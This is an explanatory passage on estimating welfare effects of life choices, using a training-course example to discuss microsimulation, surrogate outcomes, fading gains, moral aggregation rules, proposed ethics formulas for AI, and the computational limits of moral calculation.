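The last figure may be unreliable because only 42 simulated children met all the conditions. The Millennium Cohort Study covers about 19,000 real children, and the model copies them to make 100,000, so those 42 probably represent fewer than ten real children. The researchers also found the group by searching the same simulated lives they used to measure its gains, which tends to exaggerate the gains. A program that searched its records for "people like you" could make the same mistake.

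### One long jump or many short steps

The original LifeSim copies childhood data from the survey, so it can't show how a toddler's circumstances affect them as a teenager. *LifeSim Childhood* (Venkatesh, Skarda and colleagues, 2025) fills this gap by modelling the years up to 17. The University of York plans to link it to the adult model.

The adult equations predict one year at a time, using each year's results as the next year's inputs. The new childhood model instead estimates the effect of an early condition on each later age directly, which Venkatesh and colleagues call a "long jump". For the training course, the year-by-year method would predict whether the person qualifies, then which job they get, then their pay and free time, and so on. A long jump would compare former students with similar people who didn't take the course, ten years later.

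The main argument for the long jump is that errors can build up in a relay. If each yearly step overstates an effect by 2 per cent, the effect is 32 per cent too large after 14 steps. But a long jump can't easily account for changes along the way. If the 30-year-old had a child in year 4, a relay could update its predictions for the later years, while a long jump would need data on former students who had done the same.

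Venkatesh and colleagues also deal with the problem of fixed effect sizes. They run the simulation many times, each time drawing the effect sizes at random from the range the data support. The spread of the results then reflects uncertainty about the effects as well as chance events.

They tried this on an imaginary policy that raises the incomes of the poorest fifth of families with young children to the level of the next fifth, an average of £4,368 more a year. The policy added an estimated 0.40 WELLBYs per child from age 3 to 17, with a range of 0.24 to 0.57. This average covers all children, so the gain is about 2 WELLBYs for each child whose family got the money.

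The estimated savings to public services were much less certain. They averaged £13 per child a year, but the range ran from a loss of £15 to a saving of £42. They also depended on which differences between families the researchers adjusted for:

| Adjustments for differences between families | Public savings for 700,000 children |
|---|---|
| None | £242 million |
| The researchers' preferred set | £141 million |
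| A larger, more cautious set | −£46 million |

Adjusting for more variables doesn't always improve an estimate. For example, low income may make a mother depressed, and her depression may harm her child. Adjusting for her depression would then hide part of the harm that low income does. Researchers can't tell from the data which variables to adjust for, because that depends on what causes what.

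Another weakness of the welfare figures is that the survey didn't ask young children how satisfied they were, so the researchers converted parents' reports of emotional problems into a life-satisfaction score. The gain fell by about 30 per cent when they also included problems with other children, so a programmer who has to use a stand-in for welfare should try more than one.

### Early results in place of late ones

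Someone who wants to know what a course does after ten years may have only one year of results. A post on the World Bank's Development Impact blog describes the same problem in schooling, where researchers report that a programme raised test scores, but people want to know whether the children will find better jobs.

The simplest method is to assume that the early effect continues, perhaps multiplied by some factor. *Evaluating for the long term* (2026), which describes how companies judge their experiments, calls this an "autosurrogate". It would be very inaccurate for the training course. The early effect is −1.0 a year, so the program would predict a loss of 20 WELLBYs over 20 years.

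Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2019), in *The Surrogate Index*, combine several early outcomes instead. Their method has three steps:

1. Measure early outcomes, such as pay and employment, in a trial's treated and untreated groups.
2. Use a second set of data, which follows people for longer, to work out how those early outcomes predict the later one.
3. Apply that prediction to everyone in the trial, and compare the average prediction for the two groups.

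The method works only if knowing whether someone received the treatment doesn't help predict their later outcome once we know their early outcomes. This requires the early outcomes to capture every way the treatment affects the later outcome. The relationship between early and later outcomes must also be the same in both datasets.

Athey and colleagues tested the method on GAIN, a Californian programme of the 1980s that helped people on welfare benefits find work. Researchers had followed the participants for nine years, so the method's estimate could be checked against the long-term results. Athey and colleagues report that employment in the first six quarters would have been enough to estimate the programme's effect on average employment over all nine years. The standard error was also 35 per cent smaller than with the full nine years of results. Matching that precision without the method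 would require a trial about 2.4 times as large.

#### When the early signs mislead

The method can fail badly for job training, because people earn less while they study. *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) tests it on Job Corps, a large randomised trial of training for disadvantaged young Americans. The programme clearly raised earnings and employment in the fourth year, but the surrogate index substantially underestimated both effects. This is probably because low early earnings usually indicate lower ability or weaker prospects, whereas these trainees earned little because they were in class.

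The 30-year-old could get bad advice for the same reason. Suppose a long-running survey shows that people who score 5.0 at age 32 average 5.7 at 42, while those who score 6.0 at 32 average 6.1 at 42. The 30-year-old would score 5.0 at the end of the course, or 6.0 without it, so the index predicts that taking the course leads to a loss of 0.4 (5.7 instead of 6.1). In the invented case, the course leads to a gain of 0.3. The prediction is wrong because most people in the survey who scored 5.0 were not about to start a better job.

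A programmer could include "has just qualified" among the early outcomes if the survey has enough people who just qualified. They could also wait until year 3, when the students have started their new jobs. More early data won't help if all of it lacks the same information. In Job Corps, adding more background information as ordinary controls didn't improve the estimates.

### If the benefit fades

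GAIN also shows why it is risky to assume that a gain will last. In Riverside County, where staff urged people to take any available job quickly, employment and earnings rose sharply at first. *The Informativeness of Combined Experimental and Observational Data under Dynamic Selection* (2024) reports that these gains diminished over the nine years. *Long-Term Causal Inference with Many Noisy Proxies* (2026) finds that the average effect over the first eight years fell outside the confidence interval for the ninth-year effect, so even an eight-year average predicted the final year poorly.

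The training-course case makes this assumption by holding the gain of 0.3 constant for 18 years. The gain could fade because the person gets used to the new job, their skills go out of date, or the old job would have improved anyway. Suppose the gain starts at its full size when the course ends and then halves at regular intervals.

| Time for the gain to halve | Full-time course over job | Part-time course over job |
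|---|---|---|
| It never fades | +3.4 | +2.4 |
| 20 years | +2.1 | +1.7 |
| 10 years | +1.2 | +1.2 |
| 5 years | +0.1 | +0.6 |
| 4 years | −0.2 | +0.4 |

The full-time course is better than the job if the gain takes more than about 4.6 years to halve, but better than the part-time course only if the gain takes more than about ten. The part-time course brings a smaller benefit, but the person loses less while studying, so they have less to recover before the benefit fades.

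For many applicants, how quickly the gain fades matters more than the discount rate. The full-time course still led by 1.8 WELLBYs at the UK's old official rate of 3.5 per cent, but the lead almost disappeared when the gain halved every five years, even without discounting.

The total also depends on how the gain declines. Suppose 65 per cent of the gain disappears after the first year in the new job and the rest lasts. The 20-year total is then +0.1, the same as when the gain halves every five years. But if the person stays in the job until 67, the total is +1.9, compared with +0.3 when the gain keeps halving.

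It is hard to tell a lasting gain from a fading one using early data. In year 5, a gain that halves every five years has fallen only from 0.30 to 0.23. Detecting that difference would take about 12,000 people in each group, by the earlier rule of thumb for trial size. By year 10 the gain is down to 0.11, and about 1,800 people in each group would be enough. A new course can't have ten years of results, so the program has to use a rate of fading from older courses and show the user what happens if that rate is wrong.

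### How predictable is one life?

We can estimate a course's average effect well and still not know what will happen to a particular student. The best-known test of how well individual lives can be predicted is the Fragile Families Challenge, which Matthew Salganik and colleagues reported in *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (2020). They gave 160 teams of researchers data on more than 4,000 American families, with nearly 13,000 variables for each, covering a child's life from birth to age 9. The teams used the data to predict six outcomes at age 15, including the child's school grades and whether the family had been evicted. The organisers withheld some of the true answers to score the predictions.

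The best predictions of grades and material hardship had an R² of about 0.2, meaning their squared error was about a fifth lower than if they had predicted the average for everybody. For the other four outcomes, the best R² was about 0.05. A simple model with four variables did almost as well as the most complicated ones.

Suppose a program could predict life satisfaction with an R² of 0.2, and people's ratings have a standard deviation of 2 points. Its typical error would be about 1.8 points, compared with 2.0 from predicting the average for everyone. A forecast of 6.3 would often be off by six times the 0.3 points the new job is supposed to add.

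A larger survey would reduce only the errors that arise because researchers have too few cases to learn the right pattern. Ian Lundberg and colleagues, who interviewed 40 of the families for *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks* (2024), distinguish these from errors that would remain even with unlimited cases, because the data omit something important or because something important hasn't happened yet. For example, a survey of nine-year-olds can't record a car accident that happens when they are 14.

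Richer records do improve predictions of some outcomes. In *Using sequences of life-events to predict human lives* (2024), Germans Savcisens and colleagues trained a model on Danish records of about six million people, treating life events somewhat as a language model treats words. It predicted who would die in the next four years better than earlier methods. But death is easier to define than welfare, and being able to predict it doesn't mean we know how to prevent it. If people in a certain job die early, the job may be killing them, or people in poor health may be more likely to take it.

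#### Errors that cancel and errors that don't

A program can predict people's satisfaction poorly and still give good advice, because advice depends on the difference between two paths, which can be predicted more accurately than the outcome of either one. Suppose the 30-year-old is gloomier than predicted and will score a point lower whichever job they choose. Their scores become 5.3 with the new job and 5.0 with the old one, but the difference is still 0.3.

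The error that doesn't cancel is about how the course affects this particular person. Suppose two people would score 5.0 and 7.0 in their old jobs, and that after the course one of them scores 5.3 and the other 7.3. The average has risen from 6.0 to 6.3, but two quite different stories fit these numbers:

| | Person A | Person B | Average effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both gain | 5.0 to 5.3 | 7.0 to 7.3 | +0.3 |
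| One gains and one loses | 5.0 to 7.3 | 7.0 to 5.3 | +0.3 |

A randomised trial of any size can't distinguish between these possibilities, because each person follows only one path. It shows the distribution of scores in each group, but not what score a person in one group would have had in the other.

This uncertainty can change what an adviser should tell the applicant. The full-time course is better than the job only if it adds at least 0.11 points a year after the two years of study, which over 18 years makes up for the initial loss of about 2.0 WELLBYs. Suppose the effect is normally distributed across people, with a mean of 0.3 points a year. If the standard deviation is 0.2, about 17 per cent of students would have done better to keep their jobs, compared with about 35 per cent if it is 0.5. The average gain is 3.4 WELLBYs in both cases.

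A program can narrow this down by comparing groups that it can identify before the course starts. If a trial finds an effect of 0.5 among people who already enjoy studying and 0.1 among people who don't, the program should ask applicants whether they enjoy studying. The total would be +7.0 for those who do and −0.2 for those who don't, so the answer would be more useful than a better forecast of an applicant's satisfaction at 45.

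## Combine people's interests and keep the calculation feasible

The full-time course is worth 3.4 WELLBYs more to the 30-year-old than their present job. Suppose the college has only one place left, and another applicant would gain 5.0 WELLBYs from it. The 30-year-old should take the place if they consider only their own interest, but should leave it for the other applicant if they add up both people's gains with equal weight, because 5.0 is more than 3.4.

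Both calculations are correct. The first shows what is best for one person, while the second also requires deciding how much other people count. Leaving the place to the other applicant is better if a point of their welfare counts for more than 0.68 (3.4 ÷ 5.0) as much as a point of the 30-year-old's. Someone who gives strangers half weight would therefore take the place. A strict utilitarian would object to the half weight, but many people think morality lets us favour ourselves to some extent when we choose a career.

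The answer also depends on the facts. If the place might stay empty, even with equal weights the 30-year-old should give it up only if the other applicant has more than a 68 per cent chance of getting it. If the 30-year-old could study part-time instead, they would lose only 1.0 WELLBY by giving up the full-time place, so they should give it up at any weight above 0.2.

### Add, give priority or forbid

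Utilitarians add up everyone's welfare and give each point the same weight. *Prioritarians* give more weight to gains for people who are worse off. A simple version divides each gain by the person's present welfare raised to a power e. The 30-year-old's welfare is 6.0. If the other applicant's is 8.0, their gain has a weight of (6 ÷ 8)^e relative to the 30-year-old's, which is 0.75 when e is 1 and 0.56 when e is 2. The tipping point of 0.68 lies between these two weights.

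A more extreme rule chooses whichever option is best for the person who ends up worst off.

| Rule | Other applicant now at 8.0 | Other applicant now at 4.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Self-interest | Take the place | Take the place |
| Equal-weight sum | Leave it (5.0 against 3.4) | Leave it (5.0 against 3.4) |
| Priority, e = 1 | Leave it (3.75 against 3.4) | Leave it (7.5 against 3.4) |
| Priority, e = 2 | Take it (2.8 against 3.4) | Leave it (11.3 against 3.4) |
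| Best for the worst-off | Take it | Leave it |

Prioritarians give priority to the worse-off because they think a point of welfare matters less morally when it goes to someone who already has a lot of welfare. This is different from the fact that an extra pound adds less welfare as people grow richer. A program that measures gains in pounds may need to adjust for both, but one that measures them in WELLBYs has already accounted for the falling value of an extra pound.

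The priority rule also needs a zero point, even though nobody's length of life is at stake, whereas the equal-weight sum is the same wherever zero lies. If a neutral life scores 2, the two applicants are 4 and 6 points above neutral. With e at 1, the other applicant's gain has a weight of 0.67 and counts as 3.3, so the 30-year-old should take the place.

The worst-off rule ignores the size of the gains, so the worse-off applicant gets the place even if they would gain 0.1 WELLBYs and the other applicant would gain 50. *Bounded Morality* (Kanwal, Tran and Mineault, 2026) uses such a rule to represent contractualism, the view that an act is right only if one could justify it to each person it affects. The paper describes its versions of the ethical theories as deliberately schematic. It explains contractualism in terms of the strongest reasonable objection, which can favour a different applicant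 than the rule does. When the other applicant is at 8.0, the 30-year-old has the lower total, so the rule gives them the place. But the other applicant arguably has the stronger objection, because they would miss out on 5.0 WELLBYs and the 30-year-old on only 3.4.

Rights can rule out an option altogether. If the 30-year-old has accepted the college's offer, the college may have no right to take the place back, even to give it to someone who would benefit more, though the 30-year-old may still give it up. Kanwal and colleagues represent such a rule by giving any forbidden option a value of minus infinity and choosing the remaining option with the highest total. A program built this way would recommend that the 30-year-old give the place up, because the rule permits this and it raises the total, but many defenders of rights would say the 30-year-old is free to keep it.

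Scoring a rights violation as minus infinity also causes a problem when outcomes are uncertain, because even a one-in-a-billion chance of a violation, multiplied by minus infinity, is still minus infinity. Nearly every option carries some such chance and would therefore tie for last place. So a programmer has to ignore chances below some threshold or give rights a large but finite weight.

### Is one person's point worth as much as another's?

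The equal-weight sum assumes that a point of life satisfaction is worth the same for both applicants. If each of the other applicant's points is worth only two-thirds as much, their gain falls to 3.3 and the verdict changes. Such differences may average out in a large survey, but with only two people they may not.

Each rule relies on a different kind of comparison. Suppose the other applicant rates at 8.0 a life that the 30-year-old would rate at 5.5. Adjusting for this doesn't change which choice has the higher sum, because the extra 2.5 points appear in both totals and cancel. But it makes the other applicant the worse-off person, so the worst-off rule gives them the place. Stretching one person's scale can change which choice has the higher sum without changing who is worse off.

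Nobody seriously doubts that a person with severe burns is worse off than a person with a cold, so the economist Lionel Robbins seems to have gone too far when he argued in the 1930s that no observation could show whether one person's satisfaction is greater than another's. But confidence about such cases does not help much when comparing a score of 3.4 for one person with a score of 5.0 for another.

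One remedy is to rescale each person's scores so that 0 is the worst year they could realistically have and 1 is the best. If the 30-year-old's range is 4 to 8, their gain becomes 3.4 ÷ 4 = 0.85. If the other applicant's range is 3 to 9, theirs becomes 5.0 ÷ 6 = 0.83, and the 30-year-old narrowly keeps the place. This makes the units comparable only by assuming that everyone's best possible year is equally good. For example, someone with an incurable, painful illness would get a 1 for a year that a healthy person would dread.

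### The Time × Scope formula

The Time × Scope formula, a 2025 proposal for AI systems, puts the weights for people and dates into one sum:

U = Σ δ^t × wᵢ × vᵢ(t), over every party i and every time t.

Here vᵢ(t) is how well party i fares at time t, and wᵢ is how much that party counts. The time factor δ (delta) gives later effects less weight if it is below 1 and more if it is above 1. The proposal allows v to include suffering, satisfied preferences, capability, freedom and aesthetics, so someone still has to combine these into one number.

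The proposal's main example is whether to build a hydroelectric dam. The verdict is to build when δ is 0.9 and distant people have a weight of 0.2, but not to build when δ is 1.02, future people have a weight of 1.4 and animals have a weight of 1.3. The example includes no welfare figures, so nobody can check either verdict.

Invented figures show how much the settings matter. Suppose the dam brings present people 10 units of welfare a year for 50 years, then harms future people by 10 units a year for 100 years. The calculation leaves out the animals and treats the future people as "distant" under the first setting. The first setting gives a benefit of 89.5 and a harm of 0.09. The second gives a benefit of 863 and a harm of about 12,000. The two settings would still give opposite results if the yearly harm were anywhere from a fourteenth of the yearly benefit to 965 times as large. Almost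 any plausible forecast in this example falls within that range, so better forecasts would hardly help.

The second setting also counts the future twice. A person living 100 years from now gets a weight of 1.4 for being a future person and 1.02^100 = 7.2 for the date, so their welfare counts about ten times as much as a present person's. The proposal acknowledges that the time and scope settings overlap and suggests regularly checking by how much.

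When δ is above 1, distant effects dominate. At δ = 1.02, a unit of welfare in 500 years counts about 20,000 times as much as a unit now, and an endless stream of benefits has no finite total. The program therefore needs a cut-off, and because the last 35 years before it will contain about half of all the weight, the choice of cut-off can determine the verdict.

In reply to a comment about uncertainty, the author suggested multiplying each effect by a confidence term that shrinks with time, and ignoring effects after 250 years unless confidence is still above 0.15. At a steady rate of decline, confidence would still be above 0.15 after 250 years only if it fell by less than about 0.8 per cent a year. With δ at 1.02, the combined weight would then still grow by at least 1.2 per cent a year. So the program would include effects beyond 250 years only when the most distant ones still have the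 most weight.

### An "ethics calculator"

An unfinished program called the "ethics calculator" also starts from a utilitarian sum, but adds entries for rights and self-esteem. Its developer hopes it could one day stop a powerful AI system from acting unethically. The program takes a file describing a decision and scores each option against a list of good and bad changes, such as a death, physical pain, theft, spreading false information and going against one's conscience.

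The developer wrote code for every item on the list, but some of the equations were placeholders. The input files covered versions of the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it towards one other person. The program ran, but the developer warned users not to trust its outputs.

Rights have a large but finite weight. In a later write-up, the preliminary weight for a person's right to life is

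1,000,000 × (1 − h × c) ÷ (1 + 9,999 × h),

where h is how far the person is already in harm's way, from 0 to 1, and c is how far they are to blame for being there. Someone in no danger has a weight of 1,000,000, and someone in full danger through no fault of their own has a weight of 100. But the weight falls very steeply at first. A blameless person who is only 1 per cent in harm's way has a weight of about 9,900, so they have already lost 99 per cent of it. The developer had not yet worked out how to assign these percentages, and a small error in one could change the answer completely.

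In principle, facts could determine the weight of a right. When people hear of a murder or theft, they feel less safe and put effort into protecting themselves, and a researcher could try to estimate how much welfare they lose as a result. In practice, the developer chose the relative weights by "feel", then planned to try many situations and adjust any weights that led to absurd advice. This can expose inconsistencies, but the developer still decides which advice is absurd.

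The developer defines five levels of self-esteem by how much responsibility people take for their actions and emotions. He or she argues that people with more self-esteem rate more of their experiences as positive. If so, a forecast of those ratings already includes the benefit of self-esteem, so adding self-esteem separately would count that benefit twice.

A commenter objected that the code's variables had suggestive names but nothing connecting them to reality. A variable called "emotional pain" contains whatever number the user types in. The developer replied that an AI system could make the connection later, but this leaves the hardest part undone. Another commenter suggested comparing the program's weights with the damages that courts award for different injuries. Courts can be wrong about ethics, but their figures are independent of the developer.

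### More people or more years

Representing more people takes computing time that a program could have used to look further ahead. Kanwal and colleagues call the first *breadth* and the second *depth*. Breadth (b) is the number of parties plus the number of direct links between them, and depth (H) is the number of steps ahead that the program traces. Their simplified cost is

α × b + β × b × H^p,

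where α is the cost of representing each party or link, β is the cost of tracing its effects, and p, which is at least 1, sets how fast that cost grows with depth.

A family of three in which everyone affects everyone else has a breadth of 3 + 3 = 6. A class of ten has a breadth of 10 + 45 = 55. If tracing takes up most of the computation and p is 1, a computer that can follow the family for 20 years can follow the class for about two.

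Stopping the calculation early can reverse which option is judged better. In an example by Kanwal and colleagues, a website can sanction either only two extremists or also the user who connects them to two moderates. Sanctions reduce polarisation immediately but cause resentment, which spreads through the network.

| Steps traced | Sanction the extremists only | Also sanction the connector |
|---|---|---|
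| 2 | −0.297 | −0.088 |
| 10 | −0.581 | −0.715 |
| No limit | −0.634 | −0.955 |

A program that calculates two steps ahead sanctions the connector and leaves out the resentment that follows. The training course is the opposite case, since it looks bad after two years and good after nine.

Too little breadth can have the same effect. If a program treats the extremists and the connector as one group, it must sanction all three or none, so it can't consider the best option. Similarly, a program that treats all applicants as one group would calculate an average gain of 3.4 WELLBYs from the course and advise everyone to enrol, including people who dislike studying and would be worse off.

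Kanwal and colleagues conclude, plausibly, that people with the same values can disagree because they divide their limited attention differently. They also treat ethical theories as strategies that suit different circumstances, but the rules for allocating the college place give different results even with only two applicants and complete information. A utilitarian and a prioritarian would still disagree if they had more computing power, because they want to calculate different things.

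### How quickly the work grows

If a program has ten options at each of 20 steps, there are 10^20 possible sequences. A computer that checked a billion a second would need about 3,200 years.

*On the Computational Complexity of Ethics* (Stenseke, 2023) shows how the computation needed to choose the best actions depends on how they can be combined. If we already know the value of each of n actions, finding the best one takes a number of steps proportional to n, and finding the best pair takes a number proportional to n². But if any combination is possible and the actions affect each other, there are 2^n − 1 combinations to check, and still more if their order matters. With 20 possible projects, such as moving house, retraining and having a child, there are about a million combinations and 6.6 × 10^18 ordered plans.

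These are worst cases. If each year's choice has no effect on other years, the program can pick the best of the ten options in each year, which takes 200 evaluations instead of 10^20. If earlier choices matter only through the person's current situation, there are 1,000 possible situations, and the results of each choice are certain, the program can work backwards from the last year with 200,000 evaluations. It becomes much slower if it must keep track of the whole past, as it would if a life's value depended on its shape.

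Uncertainty makes the problem harder. Researchers often represent causes and effects as a network of linked probabilities. Calculating exact probabilities in an arbitrary network is *NP-hard*, meaning at least as hard as a large family of problems for which nobody has found a fast general method. Even approximating them is hard in the worst case. However, the calculation is easy for a simple chain of causes. A program can also often estimate the probabilities by simulating many lives and counting the outcomes.

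If the program can't observe everything relevant, such as whether someone is depressed, it can still find the best plan for a limited period, but this can take far too long. Stenseke reports a proof that with no end date, the problem is *undecidable*, meaning that no algorithm can always find the best plan. This matters more for a moral calculation that includes all future generations than for one person's interest, because everyone dies.

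Some problems are hard because there are too many people to attend to. A careers adviser, for example, might have 100 clients and time to see only ten a week, while the lives of the other 90 keep changing. Stenseke describes a similar problem with babysitters and restless children, and notes that in the general case, even a schedule close to the best one can be infeasible to compute.

#### Are rules easier than consequences?

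Published results conflict on whether following moral rules is quicker than calculating consequences. Reynolds (2005), in *On the Computational Complexity of Action Evaluations*, found that consequentialism and rule-based ethics belong to equivalent classes of difficulty, while hedonism is easier than either. Lindner, Mattmueller and Nebel (2019) extended the ethical judgement of single actions to whole plans. In a later analysis, summarised by Stenseke, they found that the time needed to check a plan against rules grows in proportion to the plan's length, while checking it by utilitarian standards is among the hardest problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory.

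Part of the explanation is probably that the results concern different tasks. A program can check a plan against a list of forbidden acts by looking at each act in turn. To show that a plan is the best by utilitarian standards, it must show that no other plan is better. But a rule such as "do no harm" also depends on consequences, and Lindner and colleagues found that rules about avoiding harm are hard to check as well.

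Stenseke concludes that perfect moral machines are impossible. The proofs support this if "perfect" means always finding the best option in any situation, but they do not rule out a program that compares two applicants for one place. Stenseke also notes that Mill and Sidgwick, like Bentham, offered the utilitarian principle as a standard for judging actions. A standard can be correct even if nobody can apply it exactly, although the less closely people can apply it, the less it helps them.

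### How far ahead is far enough?

A calculation of self-interest can stop when the person dies, but a moral calculation has no natural end because the choice may go on affecting others. If total yearly welfare stays constant, a program must count about 134 years of it to capture 99 per cent of the discounted total at a yearly rate of 3.5 per cent, or about 309 years at 1.5 per cent. Without discounting, no finite number of years is enough to capture that share.

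Stopping after 60 years, when the 30-year-old would be 90, would leave out 13 per cent of the total at the higher rate and 41 per cent at the lower. If total welfare grows by 1 per cent a year because the population is growing, the calculation has to cover 188 years instead of 134. Shortening the calculation is no reason to choose a higher discount rate, because the harm a choice does in 200 years doesn't depend on how much computing time is available.

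A decision depends on the difference between the options' totals, which may be much smaller than the totals themselves. If two options have the same effects after year 50, the program can stop calculating at that point, whatever the discount rate. But if the totals differ by only half a per cent, leaving out 1 per cent of the total could change which option comes out ahead.

### Effects nobody can foresee

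Suppose the 30-year-old takes the bus to college and delays another passenger by a minute. That evening the passenger and their partner conceive a child at a slightly different moment, so a different child is born. That child's descendants will do good and harm for centuries, with effects that may be far larger than 3.4 or 5.0 WELLBYs. The philosopher James Lenman argued in 2000 that ordinary actions have vast consequences of this kind, so we are *clueless* about which actions have the best consequences overall.

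One reply is that the unknown effects cancel out in an expected value. For every way that taking the bus could lead to disaster, there is an equally likely way that staying at home could. If each choice is equally likely to bring an extra million WELLBYs, that possibility adds nothing to the expected difference between them, and the program can compare them by the effects it can predict.

However, the two chances must match very closely. With equal weights, leaving the place to the other applicant is better by 1.6 WELLBYs. If the unknown effects could be a million WELLBYs in either direction, a difference of 1.6 in a million between the chances would be enough to reverse this. The reply therefore works only if we have no reason at all to favour one story over the other, which seems true of a delayed bus.

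Hilary Greaves argued in 2016 that the reply fails in cases she called *complex*, where there are real reasons on both sides and they don't mirror each other. A charity that saves children's lives may also change the size of the future population, and there are arguments both that this would be good and that it would be bad. A program can't treat these arguments as cancelling out. If its estimate of the long-term effect ranges from −50 to +80 WELLBYs, and there is no reason to favour any number in that range, it may be unable to reach an overall verdict.

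There are several ways to respond:

- Report that there is no verdict on the total, and separately show the foreseeable effects. This is honest, but the user still has to choose.
- Count only foreseeable effects. Ordinary moral advice works like this, but someone then has to explain why large effects stop mattering when they are hard to predict.
- Look for options that seem good under most of the long-term stories. Such options may not exist, or may do less good in the short term.
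- Point out that cluelessness isn't only a problem for utilitarians. Anyone who thinks consequences matter at all has to decide what to do about unknown ones.

None of these replies removes Greaves's problem. The 30-year-old may meet a future partner on the course, which would be hard to foresee. But the problem is much less serious for self-interest, because the effects on a person's own welfare end with their life and can't grow over centuries.

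The forum essay *Longtermism and Computational Complexity* raises a related objection to longtermism, the view that improving the far future is a leading moral priority. It argues that computing which long-term risks to reduce may be too hard for any finite agent, so the theory may not guide action. This problem differs from cluelessness because a faster computer or a better algorithm might help with a long calculation but can't supply missing evidence. The objection is weaker if people only need to find a risk worth reducing, rather than the best one to reduce.

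### Make the calculation manageable

*Rules of thumb* let a program reuse earlier calculations. *Assessing the Time Efficiency of Ethical Algorithms* (Stenseke and Balkenius, 2022) compares three programs in ten simulated situations, where the value of each action was a random number between −40 and +40. The first program tried every action in a situation, then searched for the best one each time the situation recurred. The second took any action with a positive value, which was faster but gave worse results. The third also tried every action, but stored the best one as a rule, and matched the first program's results with a twentieth of the computing.

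The saving depended on meeting the same situation again and on values that never changed. The 30-year-old can't try ten careers and then repeat the best one, and some experiments are too dangerous to try even once. But a program that advises thousands of applicants can store a rule such as "recommend the full-time course to people who enjoy studying", though it must retest the rule when the job market changes.

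*Truncation* means leaving out distant years or less affected people. Before truncating, a program can calculate how large the omitted effects would have to be to change the verdict. The equal-weight sum favours the other applicant by 1.6 WELLBYs over 20 years. If both applicants will live another 40 years after that, a difference of 0.04 points a year in the 30-year-old's favour would cancel the lead. The verdict is fragile, so the program should estimate the effects in later years if it has any useful data on them. If the lead were 16 WELLBYs, the difference would have to average 0.4 points a year, and stopping at year 20 would be easier to defend.

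*Sensitivity analysis* means changing the uncertain inputs and recording when the verdict changes. Changing only one input at a time can miss their combined effect. Suppose the other applicant's welfare gets a weight of 0.8, their gain is 10 per cent smaller than expected, and each of their points is worth 10 per cent less. Any one of these changes alone would leave the equal-weight verdict the same, but together they reduce the gain of 5.0 to 5.0 × 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 3.24, so the 30-year-old should take the place.

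Testing every combination of inputs can be slow. Ten inputs with five possible values each have 9,765,625 combinations. A computer can easily evaluate a formula that many times, but a simulation that takes a minute per run would need over 18 years. A program can instead test a few thousand randomly chosen combinations and report how often each option ranks first. This share isn't the probability that the option is right, because it depends on which values the programmer allowed, and because the weight given to strangers' interests is a moral choice with no true value to discover.

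The three methods work best together. The adviser can use a rule of thumb to reduce a hundred courses to three, trace each for 20 years, and then vary the weights and forecasts. If the same course comes out best every time, more computing is unlikely to change the advice, unless the program has left out something important. For example, varying the figures for two applicants won't reveal that a third wanted the place more than either.
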